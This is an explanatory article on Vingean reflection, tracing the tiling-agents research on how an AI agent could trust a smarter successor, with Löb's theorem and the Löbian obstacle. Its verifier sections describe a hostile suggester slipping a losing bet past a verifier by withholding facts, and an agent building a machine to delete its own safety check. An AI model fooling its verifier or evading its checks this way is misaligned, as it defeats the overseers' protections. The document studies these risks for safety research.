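# Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a smarter successor to keep its goal

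## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person or a computer program. Vingean reflection is an agent's reasoning about a more capable agent, whose exact actions it therefore cannot predict. Most work on the subject concerns an agent that designs its own successor, or rewrites itself, and that will reach its goal only if the successor keeps pursuing it. The central question is whether such an agent can have good reason to believe that a smarter successor will pursue the same goal.

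An agent that builds a successor smarter than itself can't check the successor's choices by working them all out itself, so its confidence has to rest on an argument about how the successor chooses. Researchers in logic and decision theory have tried to make that argument exact, and have proved that some natural versions of it fail. In their notation, A1 is the agent that decides, and A0 is the successor that it builds or turns itself into. "Trust" and "motive" have narrow technical meanings here. A1 trusts A0 if A1's decision rule permits it to build A0, and A1 has a motive to build A0 if that rule ranks building A0 above the alternatives.

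### Where the question came from

Vingean reflection is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalled that as a high-school senior in 1962 he wrote a story about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. He planned to follow it with the important story, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to believe that every writer who tries to portray an intelligence greater than their own faces the same problem.

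Thirty years later, Vinge (1993) turned this problem of craft into a forecast. *The Coming Technological Singularity* argued that machines of greater than human intelligence were probably a few decades away, and that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". The essay quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could start a chain of ever cleverer successors. Good added the condition that the first such machine had to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This condition covers only the first machine. Since the first machine builds the second, whatever made the first one docile has to carry over to its successor.

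Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff turned this into a mathematical problem in 2013. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that announced their draft, they refined the work with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at a workshop in November 2012 and returned to it at another in April 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of safe AI, hosted both workshops. The draft described agents whose decision systems approve building very similar agents with similar goals. Its main finding was that a theorem of logic obstructs the most straightforward way of formalising such an agent.

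The subject got its present name two years later, from Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's report *Vingean Reflection*. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, describes it as the fourth of six reports on the institute's research agenda. The report's central requirement, called the Vingean principle, is that an agent's trust in its successor must not depend on knowing the successor's exact actions in advance. The agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists the topic alongside decision theory, realistic world-models and logical uncertainty as part of designing highly reliable agents.

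The problem has stayed open. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties with agents that are part of the world they act on, listed Vingean reflection among the major unsolved problems. More recently, the work has shifted from agents that prove things to agents that weigh probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched some first positive results for the latter.

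### Why changing oneself counts as building another agent

Much of this literature covers self-modification and building successors together. Suppose A1 can either overwrite its own code with a program p, or install p on a second machine and then switch itself off. In both cases p is in control from then on, and A1 must decide before p has done anything, so A1 needs the same reasoning. Self-modification is therefore the special case of building a successor in which the builder hands over its own hardware and memory. In the general case, the builder may also keep running alongside its successor.

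An agent that modifies itself knows its present code, but it has to judge the new code, and it can write that code without having worked out everything the code will do. Even an agent that leaves its code unchanged faces a mild form of the problem. *Vingean reflection*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know its further thoughts in advance, or it would have no need to think them, but it would not keep thinking if it expected those thoughts to be aimed at losing.

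Demski and Garrabrant group all these cases under the name robust delegation, and they point out that the balance of power is odd. In one sense A1 has all the power, because it determines what A0 will be. But A0 is much more intelligent, and A1 may be unable to correct it afterwards, so in another sense A0 has all the power.

### Goals, utility and tiling

In the simplest models, a goal is a condition that events either meet or fail to meet, such as "the reservoir never overflows". Richer models give the agent a utility function, U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. A condition is the special case in which U is 1 if events meet the condition and 0 if they do not.

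Agents seldom know what an action will lead to, so the standard theory has them compare expected utilities. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o given a multiplied by the utility of o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

A chess program might have utility 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A cautious move that gives it a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of a draw has expected utility 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. A sharp move that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses has expected utility 0.60, so the program plays the cautious move.

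Building a successor is an action, so A1 evaluates it with the same formula, using its own utility function U. Suppose A1 considers a successor that tries to prolong games instead of winning them. U gives no value to length, so this design will usually score lower than an equally skilled one that plays to win. This is the simplest reason to expect agents to pass on their goals. However, the formula takes the probabilities P(o | a) as given, and the hard part is for A1 to get them without working through the successor's games.

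A property of an agent tiles if the agent has no motive to build successors that lack it. The word comes from the image of identical tiles covering a floor, with each agent building the next to resemble itself. Goal stability is tiling in which the preserved property is the agent's goal. An agent's decision rule and the strength of the mathematics it reasons with can also tile or fail to tile. For example, an agent's goal could pass intact through a long line of successors even if each one reasons with weaker mathematics than its builder.

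Arbital distinguishes between reflective consistency and reflective stability. A system is reflectively consistent if it can approve the construction of systems like itself, perhaps along with other kinds, and reflectively stable if it wants to think as it now does. An agent can be content with its own way of thinking and still be unable to approve a copy, because no copy can meet its standard of approval. The problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found is of this kind.

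Tiling preserves a goal whether it is good or bad. If the designers give the first agent a bad goal, every later agent inherits it and will have little reason to let anyone repair the goal. Demski and Garrabrant therefore list getting an agent to accept correction as a separate problem, and solving either problem would not solve the other.

### Theories, proofs and what a theory can prove about itself

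The early work modelled an agent that reasons by formal proof, so following it takes a little logic. In the abstract that MIRI published, Fallenstein and Soares said real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

A theory, written T, is a collection of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. For example, write S(x) for the number after x, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). PA has the axioms x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), so 1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2. A simple program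 can check a proof line by line, which makes proof an attractive standard for vetting designs.

T is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A theory with the axioms "0 = 1" and "0 ≠ 1" is inconsistent. By the ordinary rules of logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so an agent that relied on such a theory could prove any plan safe.

T is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. A theory whose only axiom is "x + 0 = 0 for every number x" is consistent, because it has no other axiom to contradict, but it is unsound because the axiom is false of the ordinary numbers. Trust in a successor requires soundness. According to a glossary page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appeared, trust between agents that share the same axioms arises from a formal proof that every later agent's conclusions will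 be true. If A0 opens a valve whenever it has proved that opening it is safe, A1 needs opening the valve to actually be safe, and the consistency of A0's proofs does not guarantee that.

For A1 to reason about A0's proofs, T must be able to express facts about proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to do this by coding strings of symbols as numbers. Statements and proofs are such strings, so "this number codes a proof of that statement" becomes a claim of arithmetic. For every statement φ, there is therefore a statement of arithmetic, □φ, which means that φ has a proof in T. (When several theories are involved, one has to specify which theory the box refers to.) □φ can be a line in one of T's own proofs, whereas "T proves φ" is a statement about T made from outside it.

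The box lets us write down what T would have to prove to establish its own soundness. The soundness schema is the set of all statements "if φ is provable in T, then φ", in symbols □φ → φ, one for each φ. It has to be a set because arithmetic contains no formula that picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic, so no single sentence can express that everything T proves is true.

Two theorems limit how much of this T can prove. Both apply to any theory that is at least as strong as PA and whose axioms a program can list. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is more general: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T can also prove a formal version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

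Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the seemingly modest statement "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA can prove the conjecture itself. More generally, if T is sound, every statement in the soundness schema is true, but T can prove only those for which it can also prove φ, so they give no useful assurance. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1". Proving □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to proving that T is consistent, and by Löb's theorem T can do this only if it also proves 0 = 1.

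These theorems have consequences for agents that reason about themselves, as Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. Their agent searches for a proof that taking the five yields x dollars and taking the ten yields y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five. P is then true, because the agent gets 5 and a conditional with a false first half, like the one about the ten, counts as true. The agent's theory can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. More time to think does not help the agent, because with enough time it finds this proof and takes the five.

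### Four grades of feasibility

Even if a theorem proves that a trustworthy chain of successors exists, the agents it describes may be impossible to build, so how far they are from buildable matters.

The worst case is an agent that is uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its decision rule, however long it runs. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant stress that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it is more powerful than anything it can reason about. It therefore cannot consider a world that contains itself or a successor of the same kind.

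Some uncomputable questions are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can keep outputting guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though in general nobody can tell when they have settled. Whether a given program will ever stop is one such question. A second program can guess "no", run the first, and change its guess to "yes" if the first stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but a "no" after a billion steps may still be wrong. The same method works for whether T proves φ. The guessing program starts with "no", goes through all possible proofs, and switches to "yes" if it finds one that proves φ. An agent that acts exactly when a proof exists, however long, is therefore at best computable in the limit.

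Limiting the length of proofs makes the agent computable, because it can try every string up to the limit and then stop with a definite answer. But this is still far from practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are more than 10^169 strings of length 100, and few interesting proofs are that short. Smarter search methods do far better than brute force on many problems, but no known method is fast on all of them.

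The remaining grade is efficiency sufficient for a bounded agent, one with limited time and memory. Every agent anyone builds will be bounded. The question about successors is hardest for such an agent, because A1 must judge A0 with what will often be less time and memory than A0 has.

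## Judging a successor without predicting its actions

### Deep Blue and the Vingean principle

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its programmers were far weaker players than Kasparov, and in most positions they could not have predicted Deep Blue's move. They could still expect it to try to win. According to Arbital, that expectation was abstract but well justified, because it came from reasoning about how Deep Blue searched.

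A chess program of this kind looks at its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line by how promising it looks. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score and that it will choose the move with the highest. Anyone who understands this procedure knows that, whatever move the program makes, no other move scored higher. The program therefore plays to win if the scores track its chances of winning. A coding error could make it choose the lowest score and play to lose, but a programmer could find the error by reading the code, without predicting how any game would go.

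This knowledge was enough to justify running the machine, though it wasn't a proof. Nobody had proved that high-scoring positions are usually won, so the programmers had to judge that from test games and from what people know about chess.

The Vingean principle requires that A1's trust in A0 not depend on predicting A0's exact actions. If A1 could predict what A0 would do in every situation, in time to act on the prediction, A1 could do the same thing itself and choose as well as A0. So if A0 chooses better than A1, A1 can't always make such predictions.

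The words "in good time" are needed because Deep Blue's programmers had its code and could in principle have worked through its calculations by hand. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person who needed one second per position would take more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle also allows A1 to know some of A0's actions. Deep Blue had a book of prepared openings, and its programmers could look up what it would play there, but they had to approve the program without knowing the rest of its moves.

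A1 therefore can't use backward induction, a standard way of reasoning about later decisions. In backward induction, the reasoner starts from the last decision, works out what the agent will choose there, and uses the answer to judge the decision before it. To judge a successor this way, A1 would have to check what A0 would do in every situation it might reach, which A1 could do only if it were already as smart as A0.

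Sensors make the list too long to check even for a fairly simple successor. If A0 has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, there are 2^n combinations of readings, and A0 may respond differently to each. Reading a sensor repeatedly has the same effect as adding sensors. One sensor read once a second for five minutes can produce 2^300 different histories, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If A1 had to approve A0's response to each history separately, it would never finish.

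Yudkowsky and Herreshoff met this problem in their 2013 draft. They wanted A1 to argue once, for all readings, that A0 believes a sensor shows a certain value only if it does show that value, so whatever A0 correctly infers from its readings is also true. To formalise this argument, they needed A1 to be able to talk about the truth of A0's beliefs in general, so they let A1 reason in set theory, which is far stronger than PA. The builder of A1 then needed a theory stronger than A1's, the builder of that builder needed a stronger one still, and so on. They thought that this need for ever stronger theories could probably be removed, but they had no proof.

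### Why ordinary expected utility breaks the principle

In the report that MIRI announced, Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected-utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle. It looks well suited to the problem because A1, without knowing what A0 will do, could assign probabilities to A0's possible actions and weigh the outcomes.

These probabilities are a problem for standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what an agent knows. Suppose A1 knows the code of a chess program A0 that makes no random choices, and knows the position on the board. A0's move can be calculated from these two facts, so A1 must give that move probability 1 and every other move probability 0, however long the calculation would take. A1 can be unsure how the human opponent will reply, because it lacks facts about the opponent, but it can't be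 unsure how A0 will answer each reply.

So the agent in the theory is logically omniscient, meaning that it has already drawn every conclusion its knowledge supports. It evaluates A0 by knowing exactly how A0 would respond to everything, which a real builder cannot do according to the principle. It also has no reason to want a successor that thinks better, because A0's thinking could only produce conclusions that A1 has already drawn. A1 might build a machine with a longer arm or a better camera, but it would gain nothing from making the machine more intelligent.

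A real A1 is uncertain about some facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet computed, such as the next move of a program whose code it has. This is computational uncertainty, also called logical uncertainty.

Economists had faced the same problem when modelling people. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) modelled people of limited rationality as agents who do not know all the logical or mathematical implications of what they know. He derived the possible states of the world from the agent's preferences instead of fixing them beforehand, and showed that under very weak conditions the agent can still be described as maximising expected utility over those states. In the chess example, this would let A1 treat both "A0 moves the bishop" and "A0 moves the rook" as possible, even though a long enough calculation would rule one of them out.

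Lipman's result suggests that the problem is the assumption of omniscience, and that weighting utilities by probabilities may be harmless. But it gives A1 little practical help, because this kind of representation describes preferences an agent already has, and A1 needs to know what probability it *should* give to A0's success. Demski and colleagues later sketched tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In 2013 and 2015, though, researchers had no method they considered satisfactory for assigning probabilities to uncomputed facts, and they worked mostly with proofs instead.

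Proofs suit the principle for two reasons. An agent that acts on proofs has only the conclusions it has derived, so we don't have to assume it knows everything its axioms imply. A short proof can also establish a fact about infinitely many cases.

### What the parent has to prove

Arbital's formal counterpart of the Vingean principle is that an agent should talk about its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there is". A1 may base its approval of A0 on the statement "whatever A0 does, it will first have found a proof that doing it is safe", but not on "A0 will open valve 3 at noon".

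In a small example, A0 controls two registers that can each hold a number. It earns $20 if it writes two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, $0 if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses $1000 if it writes anything else. The goal, G, is to earn the $20. Leaving the registers untouched is the default outcome, ∅, the harmless result when an agent finds no proof and does nothing.

If A1 judged A0 by predicting its actions, A1 would first solve the problem itself. To find two numbers with sum 8 and product 12, it would solve t² − 8t + 12 = 0 and get 2 and 6. It would then try to show that A0 writes 2 and 6. But by then A1 could write those numbers itself and wouldn't need A0.

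Under the Vingean principle, A1 proves two facts about A0's design:

1. For every action b, if A0 does b, then A0 has proved that doing b leads to G or ∅.
2. If A0 does nothing, the outcome is ∅.

With □ standing for provability in A0's theory, the first can be written

∀b (A0 does b → □(A0 does b → (G ∨ ∅)))

where ∀b means "for every action b" and ∨ means "or". The action b appears only under the quantifier, so no particular pair of numbers occurs anywhere in the statement.

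A1 can prove the first fact by reading A0's code. Suppose that only one instruction in the code writes to the registers, and that it writes the numbers x and y only after a proof checker has accepted a proof that doing so earns the $20. A1's proof then covers every pair of numbers, just as understanding Deep Blue's search supported a conclusion about all its moves.

To get this far, A1 must know the payoffs and which theory A0 uses for its proofs. It must also establish that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that nothing else in A0, or on the same machine, can write to the registers. A0's description of the registers has to match the real ones, because a valid proof about the wrong registers could cost $1000. A1 doesn't need to know the numbers, the proof, how A0 searches for proofs, or how long the search will take.

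A1 doesn't need to know whether A0 will succeed. If A0 never finds a proof, it does nothing and earns $0, and both facts still hold. They are meant to rule out the loss of $1000, but they don't help secure the $20. A successor that never acted would also pass, so to have a motive to build A0, A1 needs some further reason to think that A0 will find the answer.

The example is too easy to show why anyone would want a cleverer successor, because A1 could solve it with the quadratic formula even if the numbers were enormous. A harder problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given 600-digit number, with no condition on their sum. No known method can reliably find such a pair on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. A1 could therefore approve an A0 that has a better method of finding factors, even though A1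 could not realistically find them itself.

A1 has shown that A0 acts only if it has *proved* that the action leads to G or ∅, but A1 still has to conclude that the action *does* lead to G or ∅. If A0 reasons from the same theory as A1, Löb's theorem generally blocks this inference. In the register problem, A1 can avoid the obstacle by requiring A0 to add and multiply the two numbers first, and to write them only if the results are 8 and 12. A1 can prove that this test works without trusting any of A0's proofs. For a goal such as "the reservoir never overflows", no such calculation exists, so A0 has to act on an argument about what will happen later, and A1 has to decide whether to believe arguments it hasn't seen.

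### An untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier

It is reasonable to expect A1 to read A0's code if the code is short, but a much smarter successor may find its proofs by methods that A1 doesn't understand. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft addresses this by dividing the agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester proposes an action and a proof that the action meets the agent's standard. The verifier checks the proof line by line and allows the action only if every line is valid.

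A1 then only has to understand the verifier. The suggester could be a huge program that nobody can follow, or even one that works against the agent. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one may take great ingenuity, so the verifier can stay small while nearly all of A0's intelligence goes into the suggester.

The design works because deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never makes a valid proof invalid. A proof the verifier accepts would still be valid if the verifier also knew what the suggester had withheld, so the suggester can't use withholding to get an action approved that the verifier would otherwise have stopped. The most harm it can do by withholding information is to hold back a good action. In the register example, a hostile suggester can keep quiet about 2 and 6, which costs the agent $20, but it can't get 3 and 5 past the verifier, because their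 product is 15 and a sound theory has no proof that it is 12.

This protection has limits even for proofs. First, it depends on inaction being harmless. If the agent runs a dam in a flood, a hostile suggester can cause serious damage by proposing nothing. Second, the suggester chooses which of the provable actions to propose. If G leaves out something that people care about, a hostile suggester can look for an action that reaches G but ruins it, and the verifier will pass that action.

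In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin recently proposed a similar design for programming languages. Some languages let a running program inspect and modify itself, and even change what its own instructions mean, which makes it hard to establish anything about the program before it runs. Amin would require every such modification to carry a proof, so that one can prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps rewriting itself. The verifier in a self-modifying agent needs the same protection, because a suggester that could overwrite the verifier would not need to deceive it. Changes to the verifier must therefore pass the verifier themselves.

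The design breaks down once the agent acts on probabilities. Suppose the verifier allows any action with an expected payoff of at least $20, and the suggester proposes a free bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = $30, so the verifier allows the bet. If the verifier then learns that the coin has landed tails, the expected payoff drops to $10 and the verifier should refuse. An extra fact can overturn a correct calculation of expected payoff, but not a valid proof. A suggester that has seen the coin land tails can therefore get the bet approved by withholding the result.

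This becomes dangerous with higher stakes. Suppose a bet pays $1100 on heads and costs $1000 on tails. Its expected payoff is $50, so the verifier accepts it. A hostile suggester that sees the coin and proposes the bet only after tails will lose the agent $1000 every time, even though the verifier's arithmetic is correct. To judge how strongly the proposal itself counts against the bet, the verifier would need to know how the suggester decides what to propose, and the design was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

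Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's workaround is to make A0 observe every uncertain quantity before it acts. The suggester can then no longer hide anything, and A1 can trust A0 as before. The requirement is a severe limitation because an agent that waits until it has observed everything never has to act on a probability. Their formalism also could not represent a probability assigned before the observation. If the agent's theory stated that some quantity equals 0.7, and a sensor later added that it equals 1, the theory would prove 0.7 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

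### The tiling and naturalistic principles

The 2013 draft adds two requirements to the Vingean principle. Under the tiling principle, an agent should be reflectively consistent, that is, able to approve agents like itself. For agents made of a suggester and a verifier, this could mean that each agent gives its successor a better suggester and the same kind of verifier. A1 must then be able to approve a verifier that works just like its own. This is a modest requirement, since an agent that cannot approve an exact copy of its verifier is unlikely to be able to approve an improved one. Alone, it is too easy to meet, because an agent that approves everything approves agents like itself. It becomes hard when A1 must also have good reason to think that its successors will reach the goal.

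The naturalistic principle is that an agent should think of itself as part of the world, with no special boundary between its mind and everything else. An agent that keeps such a boundary has trouble with cases as simple as plugging in a new processor, which makes a piece of the outside world part of its mind. Rules written for one side of the boundary then have to cover something that crosses it. Separate rules for the two sides also leave a loophole. If the agent may not delete one of its own safety checks but may build any machine that it has proved useful, it could build a machine that deletes the check.

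Trust would be much easier if an agent could have one rule for outward actions and another for changes to itself. For an outward action, it would need a proof that the action reaches the goal. For a change to its own code, it would need a proof only that the changed agent will go on following these same two rules, not that the agent's later proofs will be true. If A0 is simply one more machine in the world, the second rule doesn't apply, and A1 has to show that switching A0 on leads to the goal, just as it would for a pump or a floodgate.

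## Why an agent cannot prove that its equal reasons correctly

Suppose A1 and A0 reason from the same theory T, and A1 wants to approve A0 without predicting its actions. Write Safe(b) for the statement "if A0 does b, the result is the goal G or the harmless default ∅". The natural argument for building A0 runs as follows:

1. A0 does an action b only after it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T.
2. So if A0 does b, Safe(b) has a proof in T: A0 does b → □Safe(b).
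3. If Safe(b) has a proof in T, it is true: □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. So if A0 does b, the result is G or ∅.

A1 can establish line 1 by reading A0's code, as it did with the two registers. Line 2 restates line 1 in the language of arithmetic, and line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 by elementary logic. The argument fails at line 3, the only line about whether A0's reasoning is correct.

A1 doesn't know which action A0 will choose, so it needs line 3 for every b. Each of these statements is an instance of the soundness schema for T. If A0 has infinitely many possible actions, A1 needs them combined into a single statement, "for every b, if T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)". Halbach (2026) calls the separate statements local reflection and the combined form uniform reflection in his lecture slides, *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*.

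A1's designers were willing to run it because it acts only on proofs in T, and they believe that what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, wanted an agent to be able to justify its successor with the same argument. Löb's theorem prevents this, even though the argument looks harmless and A0 may be an exact copy of A1.

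### The proof of Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, T proves φ whenever it proves □φ → φ. The proof uses three facts about provability:

- *Recording.* If T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement has a proof. T can confirm by arithmetic that the proof follows the rules.
- *Chaining.* T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ, one can join them and add ψ as the last line.
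- *Recording inside T.* T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the recording fact again, but now as a theorem of T.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct, for any φ, a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ)

In words, L means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can prove each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence that defines L.
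2. □(L → (□L → φ)). T has proved line 1, so by recording it proves that line 1 has a proof.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). By chaining, a proof of L would combine with the proof of line 1 into a proof of "if L has a proof, then φ".
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). This is chaining again, applied to the conditional inside the box.
5. □L → □□L. This is recording inside T.
6. □L → □φ. Line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 asks for, so if L has a proof, φ has one too.
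7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
8. □L → φ. Lines 6 and 7 together give "if L has a proof, then φ".
9. L. Line 8 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
10. □L. T has just proved L, so by recording it proves that L has a proof.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and by line 11 T has proved φ without using any fact about what φ means.

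Halbach gives a shorter argument, which needs only recording, that T would be inconsistent if it contained the whole soundness schema. Take a sentence γ for which T proves γ ↔ ¬□γ, so that γ means "this sentence has no proof". T then proves □γ → ¬γ, and the schema gives □γ → γ. Since □γ implies a contradiction, T proves ¬□γ. But ¬□γ is equivalent to γ, so T also proves γ and, by recording, □γ, which contradicts ¬□γ. An agent therefore could not keep the whole schema by switching to a notion of proof for which chaining fails.

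### What this means for A1

To apply the theorem to A1, let φ be Safe(b). If T proves line 3 of A1's argument for some action b, then T already proves Safe(b). So A1 can rely on A0's judgement about b only if A1's own theory proves b safe without that judgement. This defeats the purpose of building a successor whose proofs A1 hasn't seen.

If we add line 3 to T as an axiom for every b, the enlarged theory proves Safe(b) for every b. Since A0 uses the same theory, it can then prove that any action is safe. In the register puzzle, it could prove that writing 3 and 5 is safe, write them, and lose $1000. By the theorem, a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor that reasons from the same theory merely because that theory is sound. This consequence is called the Löbian obstacle.

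The obstacle also arises for agents that compare expected utilities instead of pursuing a goal that is either met or not. The agents that Fallenstein and Soares describe have a fallback policy, which fixes a default action for every observation. They take a different action only if they can prove that it has at least as much expected utility. Suppose such an agent runs a reservoir, and its fallback action has expected utility 0.5. It is considering rewriting its own code, which would also give it a new fallback policy. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the new fallback would yield a utility of 0.4 in rain and 0.7 in dry weather, which averages 0.55. If the rewritten agent always does at least as well as its new fallback, the rewrite has an expected utility of at least 0.55, and the agent should go ahead.

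The rewritten agent departs from its new fallback only when it has proved that the departure is no worse, so to justify the rewrite, the present agent must assume that such proofs are correct. If both versions use the same theory and the theory contains that assumption, then by Löb's theorem it can prove that *every* action is at least as good as the new fallback. It could prove, for example, that opening the floodgates during a flood is no worse than keeping them shut. Without the assumption, the agent can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

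A later LessWrong post, *Escaping the Loebian obstacle*, objects that an agent that acts on proofs must already believe its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this. The post argues that this belief extends to other agents' proofs and so dissolves the obstacle. This works when another agent hands A1 a finished proof, because A1 can check the proof and use its conclusion. But A1 has to decide about A0 before A0 has found its proofs, so it needs a general premise about proofs nobody has written yet. If A1's belief in soundness supplies that premise, A1 is reasoning from a stronger theory, T plus the soundness of T. A successor with the same belief would also use the stronger theory, and A1 would face the same problem again.

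### Why the theories get weaker

Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove that a weaker one is sound. For example, T+1 is the theory T with the soundness schema for T, in its uniform form, added as new axioms. The new axioms cover only proofs in T, not proofs that use the new axioms, so they do not state that T+1 is sound. Adding the soundness schema for T+1 gives T+2, and so on.

An agent that reasons from T+3 can approve a successor that reasons from T+2, because its axioms include "whatever T+2 proves is true". That successor can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. This third successor cannot use the same argument to approve another agent that uses T. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It can rewrite itself only seven times, because each rewrite, even a trivial one, uses up a level.

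Starting at an infinite level does not let the chain of successors continue forever. Mathematicians number such levels with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of those. The theory T+ω contains the soundness schemas for T, T+1, T+2 and every other finite level. An agent that uses T+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one. If it picks level one million, the chain can continue for a million more successors before it reaches T.

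Starting from ω·2 allows one more free choice. The first successor might be at ω+1000, and the thousandth after that at ω, where the agent again has to pick a finite level for its successor. A larger starting ordinal lets the chain run longer, but the chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

In practice, a finite limit may not matter much. Writing down T+n for n = 10^100 takes only a few more symbols than for n = 3, and no real chain would use up that many levels. The loss of mathematical strength is more serious, because A1 wants a smarter successor but has to give it a weaker theory.

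Logicians usually study the reverse direction, from a theory to stronger ones. According to Halbach, someone who accepts a theory should arguably accept its soundness too, and so move to a stronger theory, then repeat the step. Alan Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939. A mathematician who accepts T can move to stronger theories by reflecting on what they already believe. But a proof-based agent that uses T would first need a proof that the stronger theory T+1 is trustworthy, which T can't provide if T is consistent.

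### What a weaker theory cannot prove

When T is PA, Goodstein sequences give an example of a fact that T+1 proves and T does not. To build one, we write a starting number in base 2, with any exponents also in base 2. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. We then write the result in base 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue with increasing bases until the sequence reaches 0.

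The sequence starting from 3 is short. Since 3 = 2 + 1, the next number is (3 + 1) − 1 = 3. In base 3 this is written "3", so the next number is 4 − 1 = 3. This is smaller than the new base, 4, so changing the base no longer affects it, and the sequence counts down through 2 and 1 to 0.

The sequence that starts from 4 grows at first. The number 4 is 2², which becomes 3³ − 1 = 26. In base 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, which becomes 2·4² + 2·4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The next numbers are 60, 83 and 109. This sequence also reaches 0, but it takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps.

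In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. The proof replaces the base with ω at each step. The sequence from 4 then corresponds to these ordinals:

| Number | Written in its base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

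Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A descending sequence of ordinals must end, so the sequence of numbers must end too.

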